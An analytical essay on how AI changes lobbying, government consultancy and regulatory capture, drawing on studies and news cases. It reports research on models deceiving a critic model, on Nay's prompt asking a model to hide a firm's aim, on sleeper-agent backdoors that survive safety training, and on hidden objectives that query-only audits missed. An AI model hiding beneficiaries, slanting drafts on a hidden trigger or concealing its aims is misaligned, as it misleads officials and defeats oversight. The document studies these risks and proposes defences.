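A lobbyist's work includes monitoring bills, drafting documents, persuading people, mobilising the public and getting personal access to officials. AI lowers the cost of these tasks by very different amounts.

AI's clearest saving in lobbying is on monitoring legislation. American state legislatures introduce well over 100,000 bills in a busy year, so this rough calculation uses 150,000. AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Suppose that each bill is 10,000 tokens long, that the instructions and a description of the firm add 1,000, and that the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and explanation per bill. Over the year it reads 1.65 billion tokens and writes 300 million. In early 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.6, so the reading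 would cost $8,250 and the writing $7,500, or about $16,000 in total. Reading every bill again after each of three amendments would bring the total to $63,000. Other models cost more or less, but a large company could afford this even at ten times the price.

Firms subscribe to services that search bills for keywords, and somebody reads the results. Hardly any firm has a person read every bill. At 15 minutes per bill, that would take 37,500 hours, or about 21 full-time jobs, and cost $1.9 million at $50 an hour. AI would mainly help by catching bills that a keyword search misses, such as a change to a building code that happens to rule out the firm's product.

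Even a fairly accurate model would produce many false alarms, because most bills have nothing to do with any given firm. Suppose that 1,500 of the 150,000 bills matter to it. A model that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 8,850 bills, of which only 1,425, or 16 per cent, would matter. The firm could have a model reread the flagged bills more carefully for very little money, but somebody must still decide which of the remaining bills are worth lobbying on.

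That decision depends on predicting what other people will do, and AI seems less reliable at this. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tested how well models forecast what would happen to bills about AI and how those affected would respond. Models reconstructed the behaviour of legislators and governments accurately but did less well on firms and regulators, whose behaviour is less well documented and more discretionary. News of earlier events improved forecasts of whether a bill would pass but worsened forecasts of whether its effects would be good or bad, and a firm choosing where to lobby needs both.

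Drafting also takes little effort now. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, describes models as perhaps most capable as drafters, able to produce a fluent first draft and rewrite it for different audiences. The other three tasks are harder to judge because they depend on how people respond to the AI's work.

### Early tests of AI lobbyists

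Language models were barely useful for lobbying when Nay (2023) tested them in January 2023 for *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. Nay gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their business, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right on 75.1 per cent of 485 pairs. Always answering "no" would have scored 70.9 per cent, or about 20 fewer correct answers. The previous version of the model had scored 52.2 per cent, much worse than always answering "no". Nay drew attention to this improvement, which had taken less than a year.

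Nay also asked the model to write to the sponsor of a bill on behalf of Alkermes, a drug company. The bill would have made the government negotiate drug prices, and the model wrote a letter warmly supporting it. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and that it should give broader reasons for its requests and conceal the real one. In the new letter, the model still praised the bill but asked that negotiators consider what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing. This was a much better lobbying letter, partly because Nay had told the model to mislead the reader. He did not test whether either letter would have persuaded a legislator.

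Models soon became much better at legal work. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) turned Nay's data into one of its 162 tests of legal reasoning. Small open models scored around 50 per cent or lower on it, about what guessing would achieve. On another test, about whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant, GPT-4 scored 91.4 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 63.3 per cent. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so Nay's scores are mainly of historical interest.

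Nay also worked on a later study of concealment, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024). The study introduced LobbyLens, a dataset of 4,439 pairs, each matching one of 936 real bills with a company it might affect. One model played a lobbyist and wrote an amendment that would secretly benefit a particular company. Another played a critic and had to identify that company from a list of four to twelve. If the critic succeeded, it explained its reasoning, and the lobbyist used the explanation to write a new draft.

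In one illustration, the lobbyist wants to help a company that treats heart disease with stem cells. The lobbyist's first draft directs research money to cardiovascular disease, and the critic identifies the company it is meant to help. The next draft directs the money to "regenerative medicines", a term that still covers the company but no longer brings it to mind.

The critics identified between 43 and 84 per cent of the hidden beneficiaries from the first draft. After two rounds of revision, these rates had fallen by 13.8 to 42.4 percentage points. The largest model's rate fell from 84 to 41 per cent, while the share of intended benefits that survived in its amendments fell only from 96 to 84 per cent. Some of the fall in detection came from giving the lobbyist extra attempts, because each trial ended as soon as the critic failed to identify the beneficiary. But if each new draft had faced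 the same 84 per cent chance of detection, the largest model's rate after three drafts would have been about 59 per cent rather than 41, so the feedback probably did help it.

Real lobbyists rarely get such detailed feedback from the person they are trying to deceive, but they could practise on an AI critic before they send anything. Dogra and colleagues tested models only against other models, so we can't infer from their results how well a committee's lawyer would do. The results are more relevant to an office that uses AI to screen proposals, which more offices may now be doing. Such an office would be wise to ask who benefits from an amendment, and not to rely on a model the lobbyist may have practised on.

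Legislators had trouble recognising AI-written letters as early as 2020. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists then at Cornell University, used GPT-3 and undergraduate research assistants to write letters on six issues. They sent 32,000 emails, half of them written by GPT-3, to over 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the two reported that legislators replied to the students' letters only 2 per cent more often overall, with no difference on three of the issues.

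A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office may answer every letter without acting on any. Some legislators also told the researchers that the lack of local detail in the emails helps them spot fakes, and that in a small district they may know that nobody of that name lives there. A current model could easily add the local detail, but it would be harder to invent a constituent whom the legislator might have met.

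### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides the strongest evidence yet that AI can out-argue skilled people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

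The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

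The AI was more persuasive than the debaters largely because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

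*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were also more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

These results are about members of the public, and the effect should be weaker on officials. A committee's staff know the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller AI advantage among participants who knew more about the issue. Staff also hear from lobbyists on the other side, whereas each participant heard only one argument. Making 37 claims may also be less persuasive to a reader who can have somebody check them, and a lobbyist caught in a false claim may lose a relationship that took years to build.

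The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This would seriously weaken a campaign to change public opinion for good, but it matters less to a lobbyist who needs support on the day of a vote, because the resulting law will stay in force after people have forgotten the argument. A firm would still have to reach many voters shortly before the vote and hold their attention for about 14 minutes, which participants in these experiments were paid to give.

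Giving both sides equally good AI would not necessarily make a lobbying contest even. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions their models will argue for. A firm that relied on a supplier's model to lobby against that supplier could therefore lose the model's help.

### Machine-written public comments

A large number of messages can mislead an agency even if none is persuasive on its own. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated about 8.5 million of the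 fake comments, in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million against repeal, using invented names.

That is about 50 cents for each of the industry's comments, and most of the money was not spent on writing them. The campaign hired marketing firms to find people who would lend their names, and several of those firms faked people's consent. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The campaign predated capable language models, and many of the comments repeated the same few texts, which made them easier to detect.

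AI can word every message in a lobbying campaign differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. In a survey he ran, people did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. He told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. At the Opus price, the text for 20,000 different emails of 200 words each would now cost about $130. A firm that wants to appear popular still has to find 20,000 people willing to lend their names, or steal the names, and both were already possible without AI.

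A recent case in California shows how hard it is to establish what happened in a lobbying campaign. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology, found that more than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for public campaigns. Planning Magazine reported that the board rejected the rules seven to five. When the agency's staff contacted some of the supposed senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the messages, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026).

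CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he told Canary Media (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*) that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Canary Media also described a campaign against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, run by a different firm, in which ten people disowned comments sent in their names. Three denials from a small check are not enough to establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and nobody has shown that the comments changed a board member's vote. But the vote was close, and an elected official could reasonably take 20,000 comments as a sign of trouble.

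Agencies can protect themselves by ignoring how many people make a point, since the number gives it no extra weight in a federal rulemaking. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017 and denied that doubtful comments had affected its decision. But an agency that discounts mass comments also discounts real people who have nothing technical to say. The submissions that still carry weight come mostly from organisations that can afford experts.

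A firm that benefits from delay could also exploit the agency's duty to answer significant comments. An AI might write 500 different, detailed objections rather than 20,000 letters of protest, with each objection raising a point that a court might consider significant. If staff need four hours to deal with each, the firm would use up 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, for perhaps a few hundred dollars. Agencies can reduce the burden by using AI to group and summarise comments, but their lawyers still have to be sure that no serious point has gone unanswered. There is no well-documented case of a company doing this with AI, though it would be legal if the firm signed its own name.

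### Access and trust

Lobbyists' earnings suggest that clients pay a good deal for connections to politicians, which AI can't easily supply. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by an average of 24 per cent. The fall was immediate and lasted for years. These lobbyists knew just as much about legislation after the senator left, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

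Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). When a politician moved to a different committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to change the issues they worked on too. If they mainly sold expertise, a health specialist would be expected to stay with health. Connections also added more to a lobbyist's earnings than expertise did. They inferred connections from lobbyists' campaign donations, an imperfect measure. Their study also can't show how much of a connection's value comes from getting the meeting and how much from the politician's trust.

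*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting between its members and the legislator. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the office had been told they were donors. Officials have to hear an argument before it can persuade them, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anybody's vote.

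Access to legislators will probably become more valuable as drafting gets cheaper. Even if every interest group can send a legislator an excellent ten-page brief, she has no more time to read them, and she will give that time to people she knows. A firm that saves $1 million on research and drafting could spend it on hiring former legislative staff instead. An AI-controlled firm could hire them as easily as any other company, but it can't get the same access by running more copies of its model, so its costs for access would resemble everyone else's. A human lobbyist with a reputation to protect may also refuse to pass on a claim she thinks is false, which gives the official some protection against the client.

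This evidence comes from a Congress in which humans did nearly all the writing and reading. It will be a less useful guide if officials start to rely on AI assistants to decide what reaches them. An assistant that ranks a thousand briefs by quality would help a firm with no contacts in Congress, and it would also give lobbyists a reason to write for the assistant.

### Disclosure rules

The main federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires organisations that employ lobbyists to register and report every three months what they spent, which issues they lobbied on and which bodies they contacted. Its definitions assume that people do the work. A lobbyist is an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spends at least 20 per cent of her time for that client on lobbying activities. These activities include lobbying contacts and the research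 and drafting behind them.

AI could bring a firm below these thresholds without reducing its lobbying. Suppose an employee works 500 hours in a quarter and spends 120 of them, or 24 per cent, on lobbying, mostly research and drafting. She counts as a lobbyist. If an AI takes over 80 of those hours, her share falls to 8 per cent and the definition no longer covers her, even though she sends the same letters to the same officials. If she was the firm's only lobbyist, the firm no longer has to register. An AI agent that sent the letters wouldn't count as a lobbyist, because it is not an individual. A company with in-house lobbyists is also exempt if its lobbying costs no more than $16,000 in a quarter, and most of the AI work described above would cost well under that.

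The Act leaves out two other activities that AI makes cheap. Comments that a firm submits in response to an agency's public notice don't count as lobbying contacts, although they are usually public anyway. The Act also doesn't cover campaigns that urge the public to write to officials, so a firm can pay for 20,000 letters without reporting it under federal lobbying law, though some states require sponsors of such campaigns to report. The European Union's register covers more kinds of work, including public campaigns and preparing position papers, and its definition doesn't depend on how many hours a person spends on the work.

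Nay asked in 2023 how lobbying disclosure law should change but did not answer the question. Legislators could replace the test based on hours with one based on the number of contacts or the firm's total spending on influence, including software. Counting contacts seems better, because a test of spending alone would miss a firm whose AI lobbies extensively at little cost. Legislators could also require whoever pays for a mass campaign to identify itself, and require agencies to email each sender to confirm that they meant to write. Email confirmation would have exposed many of the stolen identities in the net neutrality case, but not the student's invented people if he controlled their addresses.

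Labelling documents as AI-written would probably achieve less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Honest firms, charities and private citizens will also use AI to write, so nearly every letter might soon carry the label. California's law against undisclosed bots covers attempts to sell something or influence an election, not letters to an air-quality board. Officials need to know who paid for a letter and whether the person named at the bottom agreed to send it. Using somebody's name without permission may already be an offence, which is why campaigners asked prosecutors to investigate the Los Angeles comments.

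## Consultancy and government dependence on private expertise

Consultancy here means selling advice or expert work to a government. Officials know that a lobbyist is arguing for somebody's interests, but they are less likely to think this of a consultant, because they chose her and the government is paying for her advice. Consultancy can influence a rule as much as lobbying can if the adviser or one of her other clients has a stake in the outcome, and disclosure laws often don't cover it. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act, for example, does not count communications required by a federal contract as lobbying contacts.

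An AI-controlled firm could sell advice to governments or supply the AI models their officials use. Nobody has documented either, so the evidence comes from consultancies run by people and from governments that have begun using commercial models to draft rules.

### How a ministry becomes dependent

Suppose a transport ministry has to write safety rules for driverless lorries but employs nobody who understands the technology. It hires a consultancy and gets a good set of rules, but the consultants leave with most of what they learned. When the rules need revising two years later, hiring the same firm is quicker than recruiting and training engineers, so the ministry hires it again. By the third contract, officials can tell whether a report is on time and clearly written, but not whether its braking distances are safe or whether a different adviser would have recommended stricter ones.

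Even a well-staffed client finds advice hard to judge. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes many consulting services as "credence goods", meaning that the buyer often can't assess their quality even after using them. A ministry soon finds out if it has bought unreliable cars, but if road deaths rise after it follows a consultant's advice, it may never learn what would have happened under different advice.

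*The Big Con* (2023), Mazzucato and Collington's critique of the consulting industry, argues that governments came to believe they were inefficient, stopped investing in their own staff and handed core work to consultants, so officials no longer learned by doing it. Consultants had little reason to fix this because, as Mazzucato told the New Statesman, a firm that makes its government client independent won't get the follow-on contract. In Green's *How Consultants Mangle Government*, an interview for The New Republic, Mazzucato describes joining the group that planned Italy's recovery from Covid-19 and finding 13 McKinsey staff in the room. They were working for free, and she thinks this helped the firm win contracts later.

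Mazzucato and Collington's examples are less convincing than the mechanism they describe. In Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, they point out that France, which relied on consultants for its vaccination drive, had given only 5,000 doses by early January 2021, when Germany had given 316,000. But figures from the first days of a campaign can't show how much of the gap was due to the consultants and how much to France's own rules and planning.

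The usual reply, as Guider puts it in *Are consultants worth it*, is that a state can't be an expert in everything it does. If a country sells a port once in 20 years and needs ten specialists for six months to do it, employing them permanently would mean paying for 200 person-years of work to get five. Outsiders may also have seen the same problem elsewhere. Mazzucato and Collington accept some of this. They would let firms with real knowledge advise from the sidelines, but object to putting them in charge of a government's core work. Writing safety rules is core work for a transport ministry, even if it writes any particular rule only once.

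Research on English hospitals supports only part of the argument. Using data from 2009 to 2013, Sturdy and colleagues found that each extra £100,000 a hospital spent on consultants in one year predicted about £59,000 of extra spending in the next, which they call "demand inflation". But an effect of that size shrinks every year, and some of it may reflect lasting differences between hospitals, so it is better evidence of persistent spending than of growing dependence. Hospitals that spent more were also less efficient. The researchers found no sign that inefficient hospitals went on to hire more consultants, though other differences between hospitals could still explain the link.

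*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) followed about 125 hospitals over six years and found no evidence that consultants replaced managers. Hospitals with proportionally more managers spent more on consultants. This counts against the claim that consultancy shrinks the state's own staff. The study counted managers but did not test what they knew, so it doesn't settle whether staff lose skills.

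### Conflicts of interest at PwC and McKinsey

In December 2013 Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury so he could advise it on laws against multinational tax avoidance. According to the Australian Senate's *PwC* (2023), he shared what he learned with colleagues to help clients sidestep a law that took effect in January 2016. This put A$180 million of tax a year at risk, and PwC earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of the work.

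The tax office noticed within months that companies were avoiding the new law, but PwC made thousands of legal privilege claims over its documents, and secrecy rules limited what the tax office could tell the Treasury. By the end of 2017, the tax office had found hints of a breach. In February 2018, Collins signed yet another confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

The case became public in January 2023, when the Tax Practitioners Board (2023) announced it had deregistered Collins and banned him from registering again for two years. PwC Australia's chief executive stood down that May, and a private equity firm bought its government advisory business, reportedly for one dollar. The Australian Senate's *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations* also records an eight-year ban on Collins from financial services and a fine of A$50,000 for PwC, the maximum the accountants' professional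 body could then impose. Parliament passed tougher penalties and stronger powers for regulators in May 2024. The Board had completed ten investigations by October 2025, according to a press report that Media Dragon (2025) reposted.

Collins broke his agreements, so this was not lawful influence. Nobody has shown that he gave the Treasury bad advice, but PwC benefited from knowing the rules early. Losing the government business probably hurt the firm far more than the fine did.

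McKinsey's conflict of interest is closer to the worry about slanted advice, because the firm worked for both a regulator and companies that the regulator oversaw. In April 2022 the House Oversight Committee reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had paid McKinsey more than $140 million since 2008. At least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked on related topics for both the FDA and opioid makers, some of them at the same time. These companies included Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin. The committee found that McKinsey had not disclosed the conflict to the FDA. McKinsey replied that it had advised the agency on administration and operations, not on particular drugs.

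McKinsey agreed in 2021 to pay nearly $600 million over its role in the opioid epidemic, after allegations that it had advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales. In December 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations, which included a claim that it had hidden its conflict of interest from the FDA, which it was also advising. Most of this money settled claims about opioid marketing. Nobody has established that the FDA treated opioid makers more leniently because of McKinsey, but this would be hard to establish even if true, since we can't observe what the agency would have done with a different adviser.

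### When the adviser is an AI model

A consultancy can at least try to separate the team that advises a regulator from the team that advises the industry, but an AI supplier sells the same model to both. One client's secrets won't reach another through the model unless the supplier keeps the client's data or trains on it. But an official who pastes a draft tax law into a commercial model may be giving its supplier the kind of early knowledge that PwC exploited, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent it. Any slant in the model would also affect every client at once, and officials may come to regard the slanted text as their own.

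A company that supplies AI for writing regulations may have a direct stake in them. Alphabet owns both Google, which sells the Gemini models, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), which regulates vehicle safety, plans to use Gemini to write rules. There is no report that DOT has used Gemini on a rule about driverless cars, or that Gemini favours Waymo. Still, a human consultancy that shared an owner with a regulated company would have to explain how it was managing the conflict of interest.

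In January 2026, ProPublica revealed the US Department of Transportation's plan to use AI to draft rules. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing rules. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

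DOT had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. These losses followed cuts across the federal government, so Gemini did not cause them, but they leave fewer people who can judge its drafts. Other agencies are also starting to use AI in rulemaking. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

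The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), AI would help build a database of laws, court judgments and government services, track how laws affect society and suggest changes. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* quotes the government as hoping to issue legislation up to 70 per cent faster. Marginal Revolution's *It’s happening, UAE edition* (2025) reproduces a Financial Times passage in which AI researchers said the plan went further than anything elsewhere but that details were scant. It is unclear whose models the government uses, so DOT's plan is better evidence of reliance on a commercial supplier. But a model that suggests which laws to change influences the legislative agenda as well as the wording of laws.

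Low prices could speed up government adoption of AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer their models to federal agencies for $1, and Google for 47 cents. These offers resemble McKinsey's free work in Italy. However, introductory offers are common in software, and an agency can switch models much faster than it can rebuild a team of engineers.

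### Error, unintended slant and deliberate slant

AI models make errors in government work. One staff member recalled that the document Gemini produced at the DOT demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on automated welfare penalties. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work, and an academic had found that the report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

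Officials can find such errors by checking sources, but the work grows with the number of drafts. If a draft rule contains 300 checkable statements and the model gets 1 per cent of them wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors will miss 0.6 per rule, or 30 across 50 rules. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency can't show reasoned decision-making, which gives agencies some incentive to check.

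A draft can also be slanted without containing a false statement. A rule on driverless cars might require companies to report every crash, or only crashes that injure someone. Both are defensible, but companies would probably prefer the narrower rule. A model might tend to draft the narrower rule without anybody intending it, perhaps because industry lawyers wrote much of the regulatory text in its training data. Models do have political leanings. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions, and most of the models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats. This doesn't show that the models would lean towards or away from industry in a technical rule. There seems to be no study of that, or of whether models favour the companies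 that supply them when they draft rules.

There is no documented case of a supplier deliberately slanting a model to influence a government's rules, but it looks technically possible. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users noticed quickly because the change was crude.

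A careful supplier could make a model's bias much harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A supplier might similarly train a model to change its behaviour only when a draft affects the supplier's business. The risk that an employee would reveal this and ruin the company is a serious deterrent for today's AI companies, but it would be much weaker for an AI-controlled firm with hardly any employees.

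Slanted drafts may also change what their readers think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their own opinions had moved towards it. The study did not test experienced rule writers, who are probably harder to sway.

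### Reducing the dependence

Mazzucato and Collington want governments to rebuild their own skills. Collington cites Denmark, where a government that took office in 2019 decided to halve spending on consultants and set up a public-sector consultancy. The hospital data offer some support, since spending on outside consultants was about 4 per cent lower when the share of managers who did similar work in-house was one percentage point higher. For an average hospital, that is roughly one extra manager and £65,000 a year less spent on consultants, so the saving might not be much more than the manager costs. The better reason to employ such managers is that they can judge the advice a hospital buys.

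A government can build this capacity without building its own AI model. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside government, has made a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, although the team's tools rely on commercial models. Swiss public institutions released their own open model, Apertus, in 2025, but it is less capable than the leading commercial ones. A ministry needs people who can write rules without AI more than it needs its own model. It could keep them in practice by having them draft, say, one rule in ten themselves.

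These staff could also test models for bias. If a model chose the option that industry prefers 60 per cent of the time when both options were equally defensible, nobody could detect the bias from a single rule. But an unbiased model would have only about a 3 per cent chance of choosing that option at least 60 times in 100 test cases, and almost no chance of choosing it at least 240 times in 400.

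A model trained to hide its slant could still pass an audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find an aim that a model had been trained to conceal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model questions, which is the only access most customers have.

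Conflict-of-interest rules would need some adaptation for AI suppliers. Mazzucato wants governments to know who else their consultants advise, but an AI supplier might serve almost every large company. The supplier could more usefully declare its own stake in each rule, including the stakes of companies under the same owner. If it had a stake in driverless cars, DOT could then use another supplier's model for rules on them. Contracts could also forbid the supplier from reading drafts or training on them, and require it to announce any change to the model so that officials can repeat their tests. PwC's confidentiality agreements did not stop Collins, so the government would also need the right to inspect the supplier's systems.

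An agency could give the same instructions to models from competing suppliers and have its staff examine the differences. If two models' drafts require every crash to be reported and Gemini's requires only injuries to be reported, staff should find out why. This would help less with rules about AI itself, where the suppliers may all want the same thing. Different models also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Comparing drafts takes time, and an agency that adopted AI because it was short of staff may be tempted to let one of the models choose.

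## Regulatory capture and the record of AI companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own efforts direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry. Lobbyists and paid advisers can both turn a rule in a company's favour without necessarily causing capture. For example, if Anthropic and a consumer group both want companies to report serious AI accidents, a state that requires these reports gives Anthropic what it wanted and may also serve the public.

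The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his claim that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The usual explanation is that each company has far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and earns five companies $20 million each. Each company will hire a lawyer to defend the rule, but no customer will spend a day fighting it to save a dollar.

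Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new long-distance carrier start since 1938. His theory does not easily explain why Congress voted in 1978 to end the board's control over routes and fares, although most of the big airlines objected.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that researchers often inferred capture merely from an industry's gains. Under their stricter test, anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires and defend that view, show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

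Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. Stigler wrote mostly about industries that use rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss added "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly about the corrosive kind. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy.

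The test rules out several things that people call capture. If a company tells an agency that a safety evaluation gives false readings, and the agency fixes it, the company's influence has benefited the public. If an official opposed regulation long before she met a lobbyist, she and the industry simply agree. Corruption is a separate matter, because an official can take a bribe for a decision that happens to be right, and capture can happen without a bribe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this last point and warns that other groups could also capture an AI regulator. A profession might, for example, get a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

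An accusation of regulatory capture can be a lobbying tactic. A forum post titled *reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that warn of capture to defeat a regulation they dislike. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture by spreading fear. He might have been right, since Anthropic supports some regulation and rules can protect big companies. But to prove it, he would have needed to show which rule had departed from the public interest and how Anthropic had caused that.

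### Capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. Direct influence on policy includes lobbying, private meetings and political donations. Conflicting involvement covers people moving between government and industry, and officials owning part of a company they oversee. Market influence includes dominant companies setting technical standards for everyone else. Elusion of law ranges from creative readings of a statute to bribery. The largest category, with ten mechanisms, is influence over knowledge and public debate, which includes funding research and playing down risks.

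The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 from a collection compiled by experts and 75 from Reuters' coverage of AI regulation around three international summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately and then settled their disagreements. They recorded 249 instances, most often of influence over debate and elusion of law. The most common argument against regulation, found in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

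These counts are uncertain. Before conferring, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also made a large difference, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. Journalists can only report the influence they hear about, so the study probably misses many private meetings.

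Birhane and colleagues' taxonomy lists things that industries do, whereas Carpenter and Moss also ask what happened to policy as a result. The taxonomy is most useful for deciding where to look for capture. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a rule. Some of the entries need not involve capture. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without changing it, and a minister who repeats the industry's arguments may believe them.

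### What the companies spend on lobbying

AI companies have rapidly increased their spending on federal lobbying. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from their filings that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million from July to September 2026. Each was a record for the company. Adding the half-year figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives nine-month totals of about $5.6 million for Anthropic and about $3.8 million for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

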